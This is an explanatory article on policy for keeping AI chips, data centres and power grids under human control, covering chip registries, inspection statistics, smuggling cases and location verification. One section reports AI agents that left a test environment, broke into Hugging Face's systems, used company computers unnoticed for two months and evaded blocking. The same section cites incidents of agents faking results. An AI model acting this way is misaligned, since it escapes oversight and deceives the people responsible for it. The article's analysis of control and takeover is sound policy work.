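# Keeping Data Centres, AI Chips and Power Grids under Human Control: Policy Proposals and Their Feasibility

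## What human control of computing and power infrastructure means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, along with networking and cooling equipment, and draws its electricity from the grid. Human control of this infrastructure means that people, not AI systems, decide who gets chips, what runs on them, when a data centre must stop and where scarce electricity goes. This has become a practical question because companies now hand work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and because software can do the work of running a data centre or a grid.

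### From the chip factory to the grid

No single person or company controls the whole chain. Each link has its own decision-maker, and each can stop something different.

| Link | Who decides | What they decide | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and a few rivals | What the chip can do, which security functions it carries, which buyers come first | Sales |
| Chip factory | Chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML | How much capacity each designer gets | Production |
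| Server | Server makers and their customers | How to join chips into machines, and where to ship them | Delivery |
| Data centre | The owner or operator | What to install, who may enter, how to run power and cooling | Network and power to any machine |
| Cloud service | The provider that rents out the machines | Which customers to accept, and on what terms | A customer's access |
| Utility | The local electricity company | When a site connects, and at what capacity | The site's supply, within contract and law |
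| Grid operator | The body that balances a region's supply and demand | Dispatch, meaning which generators run and at what output | Supply to sites or districts in an emergency |

Governments act on several links at once, through export licences, subsidies, building permits and the rules for connecting to the grid.

Most AI developers rent their chips, as Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and outside China three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the rental market. The people who know what a program is for therefore often work for a different firm from the people who can disconnect the computers it runs on. The electric utility knows even less than the cloud company. It supplies a large load, a single site whose demand is big enough to affect the grid, and its meter doesn't show what the site computes.

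### Three senses of control

"Control" can mean at least three things here, and a person can have one without the others. *Formal authority* is the legal or organisational right to make a decision. The *actual decision* is the human or machine judgement that determined the outcome. The *ability to intervene* is the practical power to stop or reverse what a system is doing, which requires noticing the problem, deciding what to do and acting before the damage becomes irreversible.

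A hypothetical data centre draws 100 megawatts. Its contract requires it to cut its power use by 30 megawatts within ten minutes when the grid runs short (a cut known as curtailment). An AI system chooses which computing jobs to pause, and the night manager has to approve the plan. When a request arrives one evening, her screen shows only the text "30 MW plan ready" and a button, so she approves the plan without seeing that it pauses a hospital's image analysis and lets a company's experimental training run continue.

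The contract and her job description gave her formal authority. She did not make the decision, because she saw neither the jobs nor the alternatives, and nothing she knew could have changed the result. Even if she had spotted the hospital's name and refused, she would have had ten minutes to work out another plan by hand, which takes forty, and the engineer who last did it has left the company. She could have intervened only by cutting power to a whole hall, which would have affected the hospital anyway. A technician standing next to the breakers can also intervene crudely, but has no authority to do so.

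The fixes also differ. A list of the affected jobs, two alternative plans and enough time to read them would let her make the actual decision again, at least if she resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A rehearsed manual procedure that takes five minutes would let her intervene. A rule that merely requires "human approval" would do neither, because it changes only her job description.

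### Losing control abruptly

Loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It can happen abruptly, when a system acts on infrastructure without permission, and since July 2026 there has been a documented case.

While OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing some of its most capable models, agents running on them left their closed test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI software. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face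 attack, says report*, the investigators found that 688 agents had joined the attack without human direction. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was not part of their test, but nearly all of them took part anyway.

For the control of infrastructure, what happened inside OpenAI matters more than the break-in. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents also gained access to a cluster of the company's own computers, and that for two months nobody realised what they were doing. Staff did notice part of the activity in May and blocked the access they had found, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, but the agents kept finding other routes through June. OpenAI had formal authority over all its machines throughout, but the agents made the actual decisions. The company could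 have intervened at any time if it had understood what they were doing.

Engadget reads the case as a failure of safeguards in a research set-up with deliberately limited protections, not as a sign of an imminent takeover, and that seems fair. It was also an intrusion into computers, which is well short of seizing a power supply. But it was not an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts that METR's risk report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, though that count includes faked results as well as escapes. The outside evidence is also thinner than its 91 pages suggest, because OpenAI set the terms, restricted the investigators to the single week of the attack and admitted them to its offices for only a few days, The Indian Express reports.

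### Losing control gradually

People can also lose control without a break-in, by delegating one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until their approval is a formality. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument, in six steps, that this could happen to whole societies.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
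2. Two forces keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. And the systems need human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect the people who supply it.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both forces weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Economic power buys policy, and the policy brings more economic power.
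6. If several systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may in the end be unable to secure their own survival.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A government today needs officials to run its offices and soldiers to enforce its orders, and both can refuse. If AI systems replace them, that possibility of refusal disappears, even though no law has changed. Competition drives the replacement, because a firm that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive to run than one that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose. This could happen without any AI system scheming. Politicians would still sign the laws, and people would remain sovereign in name, while AI systems advised on the laws, drafted them and carried them out. In the severe version, AI systems also outcompete people for land, electricity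 and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks rich.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. In that middle stage a data centre manager keeps her formal authority, so that authority is a poor measure of how much control has shifted to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and, for good, every realistic means of getting it back. By that standard, a grid operator who delegates dispatch to software but keeps trained staff and a working manual mode has given up very little permanently, but would give up much more by dismissing the staff, even if the software stayed the same.

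Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between social systems can weaken human control as easily as they protect it. States regulate markets and voters replace governments, but tobacco companies also used their money to shape both policy and culture. Using one system to fix another can also just move the problem. If the state supports citizens who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

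Jedlička (2026) makes the better criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He says the feedback loops in such scenarios all reinforce the danger and none slows it. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have responded to other disruptive technologies by organising, striking, legislating and sometimes fighting. He thinks the anticipation of powerful AI could itself set off major conflict before the systems arrive. Some evidence of such a reaction already exists in California, where the governor vetoed a shutdown requirement for AI in 2024 but told an expert panel to consider one on 18 September 2026.

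Jedlička's criticism weakens the forecast more than the mechanism behind it. He shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed or come before the trained staff have gone. Kulveit and colleagues, however, do not measure the pressure they describe. People designing rules for a data centre or a control room still do not need to predict the fate of civilisation, because the local version of the argument assumes only that checking a machine's decisions takes more work than accepting them, which few operators would dispute.

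### Why policy starts with the hardware

Both routes operate through software, but many proposals concern chips and power lines. The usual justification comes from Sastry and colleagues, who compare the inputs to AI (data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, meaning processing power) and find that only compute scores high on four properties that make something governable. For example, anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, whereas a chip has a physical location and can serve only one user at a time.

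*Detectability.* Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, with power and cooling to match, which makes the sites detectable. This is still true of large sites in 2026, as they have grown, though Sastry and colleagues warned that operators could hide some sites underground or spread training over many smaller ones. It is much harder to detect what happens inside a data centre, because an observer can't tell from the outside whether it is training an AI model or serving web pages. The OpenAI case shows that even an owner can fail to see what its machines are doing.

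Chips are *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others off it, as a last resort by disconnecting its network or power. This is still true, but one of the 2024 paper's supporting claims, that an owner can easily expel intruders after detecting them, has not held up well. In May 2026 OpenAI detected and blocked some of the activity, but it had not expelled the agents by July.

Computing power is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their speed measured. Electricity use also helps to estimate how many chips a site can run. An eight-chip Nvidia system of the H100 generation draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 such chips need about 25 megawatts before cooling, and a 100-megawatt connection can power at most about 78,000. The same calculation works for newer chips, using their own power figures. However, the number of chips is an imperfect measure of danger, because developers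 can improve a finished model with little extra compute, and running a single copy takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

*Concentration of supply.* Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI processors, TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips (a figure for 2020), and ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC relies on. A lawmaker in 2026 should ask for current figures, because this property describes a market, while the other three follow from the nature of chips. Sastry and colleagues said the concentration could change. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and China was building up its own chipmaking when the paper appeared. ASML's position is likely to outlast Nvidia's, because lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

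Another advantage of regulating high-end AI chips for data centres is that they are a small share of all chips. In 2022 they made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) at Cambridge, some of whose researchers co-wrote the paper. The share has very probably risen since, but a rule limited to these chips would still not affect phones, cars or games consoles.

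Electricity shares most of these properties. Utilities meter it, a breaker can cut it off, and the operator of a large data centre has to apply for a grid connection years ahead. Many companies generate power, but usually only one body operates the grid in a given area. On-site generators weaken all of this, because a data centre that makes its own power keeps running when the utility opens the breaker.

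### The view that people are already in charge

A sceptic can accept the points above and still see no need for new measures. Every chip has an owner, contracts set out what customers may run, utilities may disconnect a site that endangers the grid, and safety law already holds someone responsible for electrical equipment. On this view, an AI system controls infrastructure only to the extent that an owner lets it, and owners have every reason to be careful with machines worth billions.

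Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, supplies the best premise for this position, although he does not hold it himself. AI is software on chips that people provide and power, and it has no innate control over the chips or the power. People therefore keep effective control if they keep the power switches physical and do not fully digitise them. Tao also counts markets and existing law as the first two lines of defence, since developers already work hard on cybersecurity because customers avoid insecure products. He still calls for new legislation, because market pressure weakens where the interests of developers and customers do not coincide with safety, and existing law fits machine decisions badly. He also expects a rule about manual switches to be very hard to enforce, because so many people with such different motives use AI.

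Data centres already have owners with formal authority over them, as the sceptic says, so no government needs to create one. Existing rules do less to ensure that a person makes the actual decision, because contracts and safety law mostly assign responsibility for an outcome and seldom depend on whether a person's judgement produced it. The ability to intervene is also limited, since a switch covers only one building. AI services run across many data centres in different countries, with backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage, as The Indian Express (2026) notes in an article on emergency shutdown. An owner who can cut the power still has to know that this is the right building and that the same system is not running in another one.

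## Registering chips and data centres

To cut the power to the right building, someone has to know which buildings hold AI chips and who owns them. A chip registry would supply part of this information by recording individual AI chips, their owners and their locations, with owners updating the record at each transfer. Similar registers exist for cars, shares and nuclear material. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that a registry for AI chips would not be technically difficult to keep, because so few companies make the chips.

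### A chip's life on the register

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, evaluated a registration rule for the United States in April 2024, and others have since added details. The steps are as follows.

1. The regulator decides which chips count. US export law already has two categories for high-performance chips and the computers built from them, and the Chip Security Act, a Senate bill of May 2025, would reuse both, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A fixed performance limit invites designs just beneath it. Nvidia developed its H20 chip to comply with one set of export controls, and in April 2025 the government restricted the H20 as well, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It is safer to include doubtful models at first, since a regulator can drop a model later but will struggle to trace chips that it never recorded.

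2. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifier. Makers already mark chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. A secret key inside the chip is stronger, because it allows attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its identity, which an inspector can check electronically. Convergence Analysis thought in 2024 that the US would leave such hardware features out, as they were difficult to build and probably possible to bypass. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats attestation as something that existing chips can already do.

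3. The chip company reports the first sale, with the model, the identifier and the buyer. In 2024 this duty would have fallen on only two or three American firms, including Nvidia and AMD, since most other designers kept their chips and rented out access to them. Chips that nobody sells need an entry when their maker installs them.

4. Seller and buyer both confirm every later transfer within a deadline, say seven days. The seller's word is not enough, since a seller could report a sale that never took place. The registry checks each company's identity and real owners once, when the company opens an account. An exemption for small purchases would spare people who buy a graphics card for games, but the registry has to add up each buyer's orders. Prosecutors in Singapore say that two companies with an executive in common bought 917 servers in 41 transactions within ten months, according to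 Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

5. Owners report repairs that move a chip from one server to another. Chips usually travel inside servers, so the record has to link the two numbers, and it soon becomes useless if technicians swap parts without updating it.

6. The owner reports chips that it has scrapped or lost. Used AI chips keep a resale value, so a company that claims to have destroyed several thousand of them should expect a visit.

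### A government agency or an international body

Convergence Analysis would give the register to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A president could order this without a new law, and BIS already has legal powers over the companies that matter most. Sales between foreign companies would be harder to cover. The US has long made American firms report transfers of military goods, but it has no precedent for making one foreign company report a sale to another. To do so, the US would have to extend the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off American supplies to companies that refuse. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to such a rule as surveillance.

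The alternative is an international non-profit organisation that keeps one register for all countries. Governments outside the US might trust it more, especially if it published its entries by default, as its proponents want. It would have no power to punish anyone, so it would have to rely on a treaty and national regulators, or on financial incentives. In one version, the chip's maker deposits 5 per cent of the price, and whoever holds the chip gets the money back over five years by keeping its entry up to date. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit is $2,000, returned at $400 a year, and the registry would know to look for the chip if an instalment went unclaimed. However, the deposit would do little to deter smuggling. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can fetch one and a half times to twice the manufacturer's price, so the seller of a $40,000 chip would gain at least $20,000 and forfeit at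 most $2,000.

The two designs can also work together. States keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency audits them. A chip registry could likewise begin with the US recording first sales by two or three firms, and add an international auditor later. If the registry began only after a treaty, it would miss every chip sold before then.

### Counting what is missing

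The register allows a simple accounting check:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared by their holders − chips scrapped

Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 chips, holders declare 945,000 and owners have scrapped 40,000. That leaves 15,000 unaccounted for. Some will be in lorries or repair shops. The register lists the last holder of each chip, so the regulator knows whom to ask.

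This check compares one set of statements with another, so it misses false statements that are consistent with each other. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC could have reported its production accurately but named the wrong customer, and the subtraction would still have come to zero as long as the front companies kept declaring the chips. Other documents can expose some of this deception. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached Chinese users.

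Eventually somebody has to go and look, and nobody can look at a million chips. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, a chip picked at random from the register is present with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent picks are all present with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of chips are missing, 300 inspections give a probability P of about 95 per cent of finding at least one missing chip, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. For the same probability, a regulator needs 59 inspections if 5 per cent are missing and about 3,000 if only 0.1 per cent are. The size of the stock hardly affects these numbers, but a given percentage of a larger stock is more chips. One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a serious AI project. A regulator should therefore first decide how many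 missing chips it could tolerate and work out the missing fraction *f* from that.

Inspectors can also spread the work over time. Fifty random checks a month would have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding a 1 per cent loss in the first month, but more than a 99 per cent chance within a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that this favours the inspector because a cheater must escape detection at every check. It borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. The model assumes a penalty large enough to matter.

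The formula fails if the picks are not really random or an inspector cannot recognise a missing chip.

- Inspectors have to draw from the register and then ask to see those particular chips. If they pick from the shelves, they will never pick a missing one.
- Notice of a visit gives the owner time to prepare. So does a choice of which site to show.
- Missing chips tend to be missing together. If they all left one warehouse, 300 checks in a different building say nothing about them.
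- The formula assumes that every inspection of a missing chip reveals the absence. If inspectors notice only a share *d* of absences, P falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. At one half, the 300 inspections become about 600. If a convincing substitute always deceives them, no number of inspections is enough.
- Clerical errors cause false alarms. When 1 per cent of entries are out of date for innocent reasons, nearly every sample of 300 will turn up a "missing" chip, and people stop taking the result seriously.

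### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three people linked to an American server maker, which press reports identify as Super Micro Computer (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false documents presented it as the end user. It also alleges that many of the servers went on to China in unmarked boxes, including $510 million worth within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

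The buyer still had to show the servers to auditors. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas instead. They say the defendants put some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025, and used some again, with serial-number labels attached, for a Commerce Department inspection. One of the three defendants, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two, one of them a Super Micro co-founder, remain allegations, and the company itself is not a defendant.

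A registry would not have stopped the first sale, because the Southeast Asian company really did buy the servers and would have confirmed the transfer. The servers were then moved on without any record. Only a check on the chips themselves could have exposed this, and reading labels is a poor check. An inspector who switched on a random selection of servers and requested a signed attestation of each chip's identity would have received none from the dummy servers, which cannot produce one. Location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, would apply the same idea remotely.

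### The Megaspeed gap

The accounting check would suit a case like Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. If the difference of about 50,000, or 37 per cent, were missing, seven random picks from a complete list of the imports would have a 95 per cent chance of including a missing processor. Missing processors were not necessarily smuggled, since hardware in storage or between sites would also leave a gap, and Epoch AI treats the number of chips that reached China as uncertain.

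The Commerce Department started investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In late November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). It also listed six other companies, and the listed companies can now expect the department to refuse most licence applications, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing does not prove a crime, and as of mid-November the authorities had disclosed no charges. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to count its processors. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that the processors left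 Malaysia, but his government's investigation had not established whether any did, Tom's Hardware reports.

Two years after the first suspicions, a law firm was still counting the hardware. With a registry, investigators would have known in 2024 which serial numbers to ask for, but not where the missing hardware was.

Random inspections would also improve estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that many Nvidia H100 chips) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling cases is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but allows anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Inspecting a random sample of chips from a complete register could settle the question because, unlike indictments, it would also cover smugglers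 who have not been caught.

### Who would do the inspecting

BIS would struggle to do this work alone. Avellar reports that in July 2026 the agency's small budget and outdated technology were already hampering its checks, and that the $450 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year would not close the gap. The servers in the Super Micro case alone cost more than five times that sum. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the near impossibility of stopping smugglers to the agency's lack of resources. Convergence Analysis points out that a president who ordered BIS to keep a chip registry could not fund it, because new money generally needs congressional approval.

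Fines may be a source of income. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling semiconductor technology to China in the twelve months to May 2026. But $252 million of that came from one settlement over chip-making equipment, which is little evidence of how well BIS tracks finished chips. Fortune also found that the smuggling had not stopped.

Avellar therefore looks for methods that need few extra officials. Automated checks and video tours would come first, and inspectors would visit only when something looked wrong or the export was especially risky. However, an owner can stage a video or generate one with AI. Private auditors accredited by BIS could make many of the visits, but no accreditation system exists yet. The Super Micro case is a reason for caution, because the dummies were built for inspections that included the manufacturer's own audit.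 An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays has a reason not to look closely. BIS could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors and choosing the sample they inspect.

### What data centres already report

Data centres also appear in energy records because they need electricity. Since 2024, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each site's owner, operator, location, and energy and water use to a European database. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

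In the US, federal reliability duties have so far fallen on the companies that run the grid. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, issued an urgent alert about large computing loads because it was concerned about grid stability, not AI. It told grid companies to collect technical data and study the risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026).

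NERC now wants data centres themselves to register. Its first draft covered sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or more. On 16 July the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computing loads by 31 December and to write criteria for registering the companies responsible (FERC, 2026). A new draft in August created separate registrations for a site's owner and its operator (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). By October the proposed rules covered only sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2 December 2026). They become binding only if FERC approves them.

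Two other US records are also only proposals. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, asked FERC on 16 November to approve a registry of sites of 50 megawatts or more. A Senate bill released on 30 September would require new reporting on data centres' electricity demand, according to The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026).

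None of these records would show who controls a site in practice. NERC's separate entries for owner and operator come closest, but both identify a company with formal authority. For the night manager's data centre, the register would list her employer but not the customers, the AI system that chose the jobs, or the fact that nobody on the night shift could draw up a plan by hand. A regulator interested in human control would have to ask other questions, such as which software may start or stop jobs without approval, who can overrule it at night, and when that person last practised doing so. These answers change more often than a site's grid connection, so an annual form would not be enough.

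### How small a site should count

The thresholds differ far more than they seem to. They correspond to roughly these numbers of chips, assuming the power draw of an eight-chip H100 system.

| Record | Threshold | H100 chips, at most | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy database | 0.5 MW of computing equipment | 390 | In force |
| NERC, first draft | 20 MW | 15,700 | Replaced |
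| NERC, final proposal | 50 MW | 39,000 | Before FERC |
| PJM registry | 50 MW | 39,000 | Before FERC |

Since the American thresholds apply to the whole site, cooling would lower the real numbers.

NERC's final threshold would cover the sites that train the largest models. It would miss most of the sites that could run them, because running a model takes far less compute than training one. If one copy of a large model needs 16 chips, a site just too small for NERC's register could run about 2,400 copies at once, and a site just too small for the EU database could run 24. A stolen or escaped model could therefore run at many unregistered sites.

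A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as software and chips improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 40,000 chips to train today would take 5,000 three years from now, drawing about 6 megawatts. A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule, but each reduction would bring in more small operators, who are least able to handle the paperwork and seldom do anything dangerous. To limit the burden, the regulator could ask small sites only for an address, an owner and an emergency contact, and keep detailed questions for large ones.

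Developers can also stay under a threshold by splitting a project among several sites. The Senate bill's rules on who pays for grid costs address this by adding together sites under common ownership and by counting a project built in phases at its expected full size once that reaches 20 megawatts. Registering individual chips would also help, because a chip would stay on the register however small the building it is in. Training spread over many separately owned computers would be harder to detect. The Asterisk essay expected such training to be much less efficient, but it dates from 2023, and a regulator should check whether this still holds before relying on it. Finding undeclared sites requires outside evidence, such as satellite images.

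### Secrecy and its price

Companies object that a register of chip numbers would reveal their plans to competitors, and that a list of exact locations would be useful to thieves and saboteurs. In Texas, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions about electricity, water and other matters to the developers of over 400 data centre projects, and 95 per cent of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish individual answers. By 3 December 2026 only six projects had indicated that they would be open to this, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT has since offered to publish each project's county instead of its exact coordinates.

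The Texas figures support a confidential register with published totals over one that is open by default, though they do not show that the confidential answers were accurate. Confidentiality would also deny the data to journalists and researchers, who found several of the diversion cases. Approved researchers could get access under conditions, as already happens with census and health records. A chip registry can leave out the most sensitive information, the code and data on the chips, and record only who holds each chip and where.

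Convergence Analysis raises a political worry that is harder to answer. A registry restricts nothing by itself, but it makes it much easier to impose restrictions later, such as a cap on how much compute one company may own. Supporters see this as an advantage. A company that opposes such caps has good reason to fight the registry now, and assurances from today's officials will not bind their successors. A law could limit how the data may be used and require a new vote before any other use. Legislators can repeal such a limit, but they would have to do so in public.

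## Building location checks and operating licences into chips

A chip registry depends on what owners report and what inspectors can recognise on visits. Regulators could rely less on both if the chips themselves supplied evidence. Existing AI chips can prove their identity, and a software update would probably let many of them prove roughly where they are. Chips that need permission to keep working are a much bigger step, and so far they are mostly proposals.

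### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip, where the owner should be unable to read it, and issues a certificate containing the matching public key. The chip can sign messages with its private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures but cannot use that key to forge them. An inspector would proceed as follows.

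1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of its firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs it).
3. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint with its private key and sends them back.
4. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware.

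The random number prevents an owner from recording an old answer and playing it back.

Nvidia fuses such keys into its H100 chips at the factory, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey by a computer engineer at the University of Chester. Nvidia designed the feature for cloud customers who want to hide their data from the company that runs the machines. It does not protect the chip against someone with tools and physical access, and an owner who wants to deceive a regulator has both. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's comparable technology for ordinary processors, so Nvidia's may be vulnerable too.

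Attestation is also weaker evidence of what software a chip is running than of which chip it is. A correct fingerprint shows that the chip started with approved firmware, but not which model it is training. Proving which model is being trained would require a joint attestation from the hundreds or thousands of chips working on the same job. Ansari found in April 2026 that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips.

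### Timing the reply

The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location is to measure the delay in this exchange. It doesn't rely on satellite positioning because satellite signals often fail to penetrate data centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. Suppose an exporter is allowed to send chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a trusted "landmark" server stands in Singapore.

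1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts the clock.
2. The chip signs the number and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance that the signal could have covered.
5. Other landmarks do the same. Each result puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

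The calculation in step 4 is

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 1.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be on China's Hainan island, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because signals travel faster by radio through the air than through fibre.

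| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Rules out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km | Yes |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Yes |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | No |

Network delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Cables take detours, routers hold data briefly, and the chip needs time to sign its reply, all of which lengthen the round trip. Nothing can shorten it below the time that light needs. An owner can slow a reply, but cannot make a chip in Hainan answer a signal from Singapore within 3 milliseconds. AI Frontiers notes that a deliberately slowed reply gives a wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which a regulator could treat as a sign of tampering.

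Honest owners with slow connections can also fail the check. If the network doubles the minimum travel time, a chip 1,000 kilometres from the landmark looks as if it could be 2,000 kilometres away, and the check can no longer exclude Hainan. In general, if the network multiplies the minimum time by *k* and the nearest forbidden place is *D* kilometres from the landmark, the chip has to be within *D*/*k* kilometres of the landmark to pass. Repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply removes the effect of temporary congestion but not the delay from a long cable route, for which the regulator needs a closer landmark.

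Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait.

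Location checks depend on the private key staying in the chip. If someone extracted it, a computer next to the landmark could respond in place of a chip on another continent. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Extracting one would take highly specialised tools, but a well-funded smuggler might obtain them.

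Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an approach that needs no nearby landmarks. Machines sold together regularly check that they are still close to one another. This makes it harder to steal a few servers undetected, but it would not catch a front company that ships on an entire order, because the machines stay together.

### Chips that pass and chips that stay silent

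A delay check cannot show who is using a chip or why. This protects privacy but limits the check's usefulness for human control. A company can rent a chip abroad without importing any hardware, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, and that chip would pass every time. The computers that OpenAI's agents got into would also pass, because they never moved.

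The check also works only while a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar warns that it reveals little about a chip's location during shipping and storage, before installation. A diverted chip may never reconnect to the landmark, in which case the regulator knows that it has stopped responding but not where it went.

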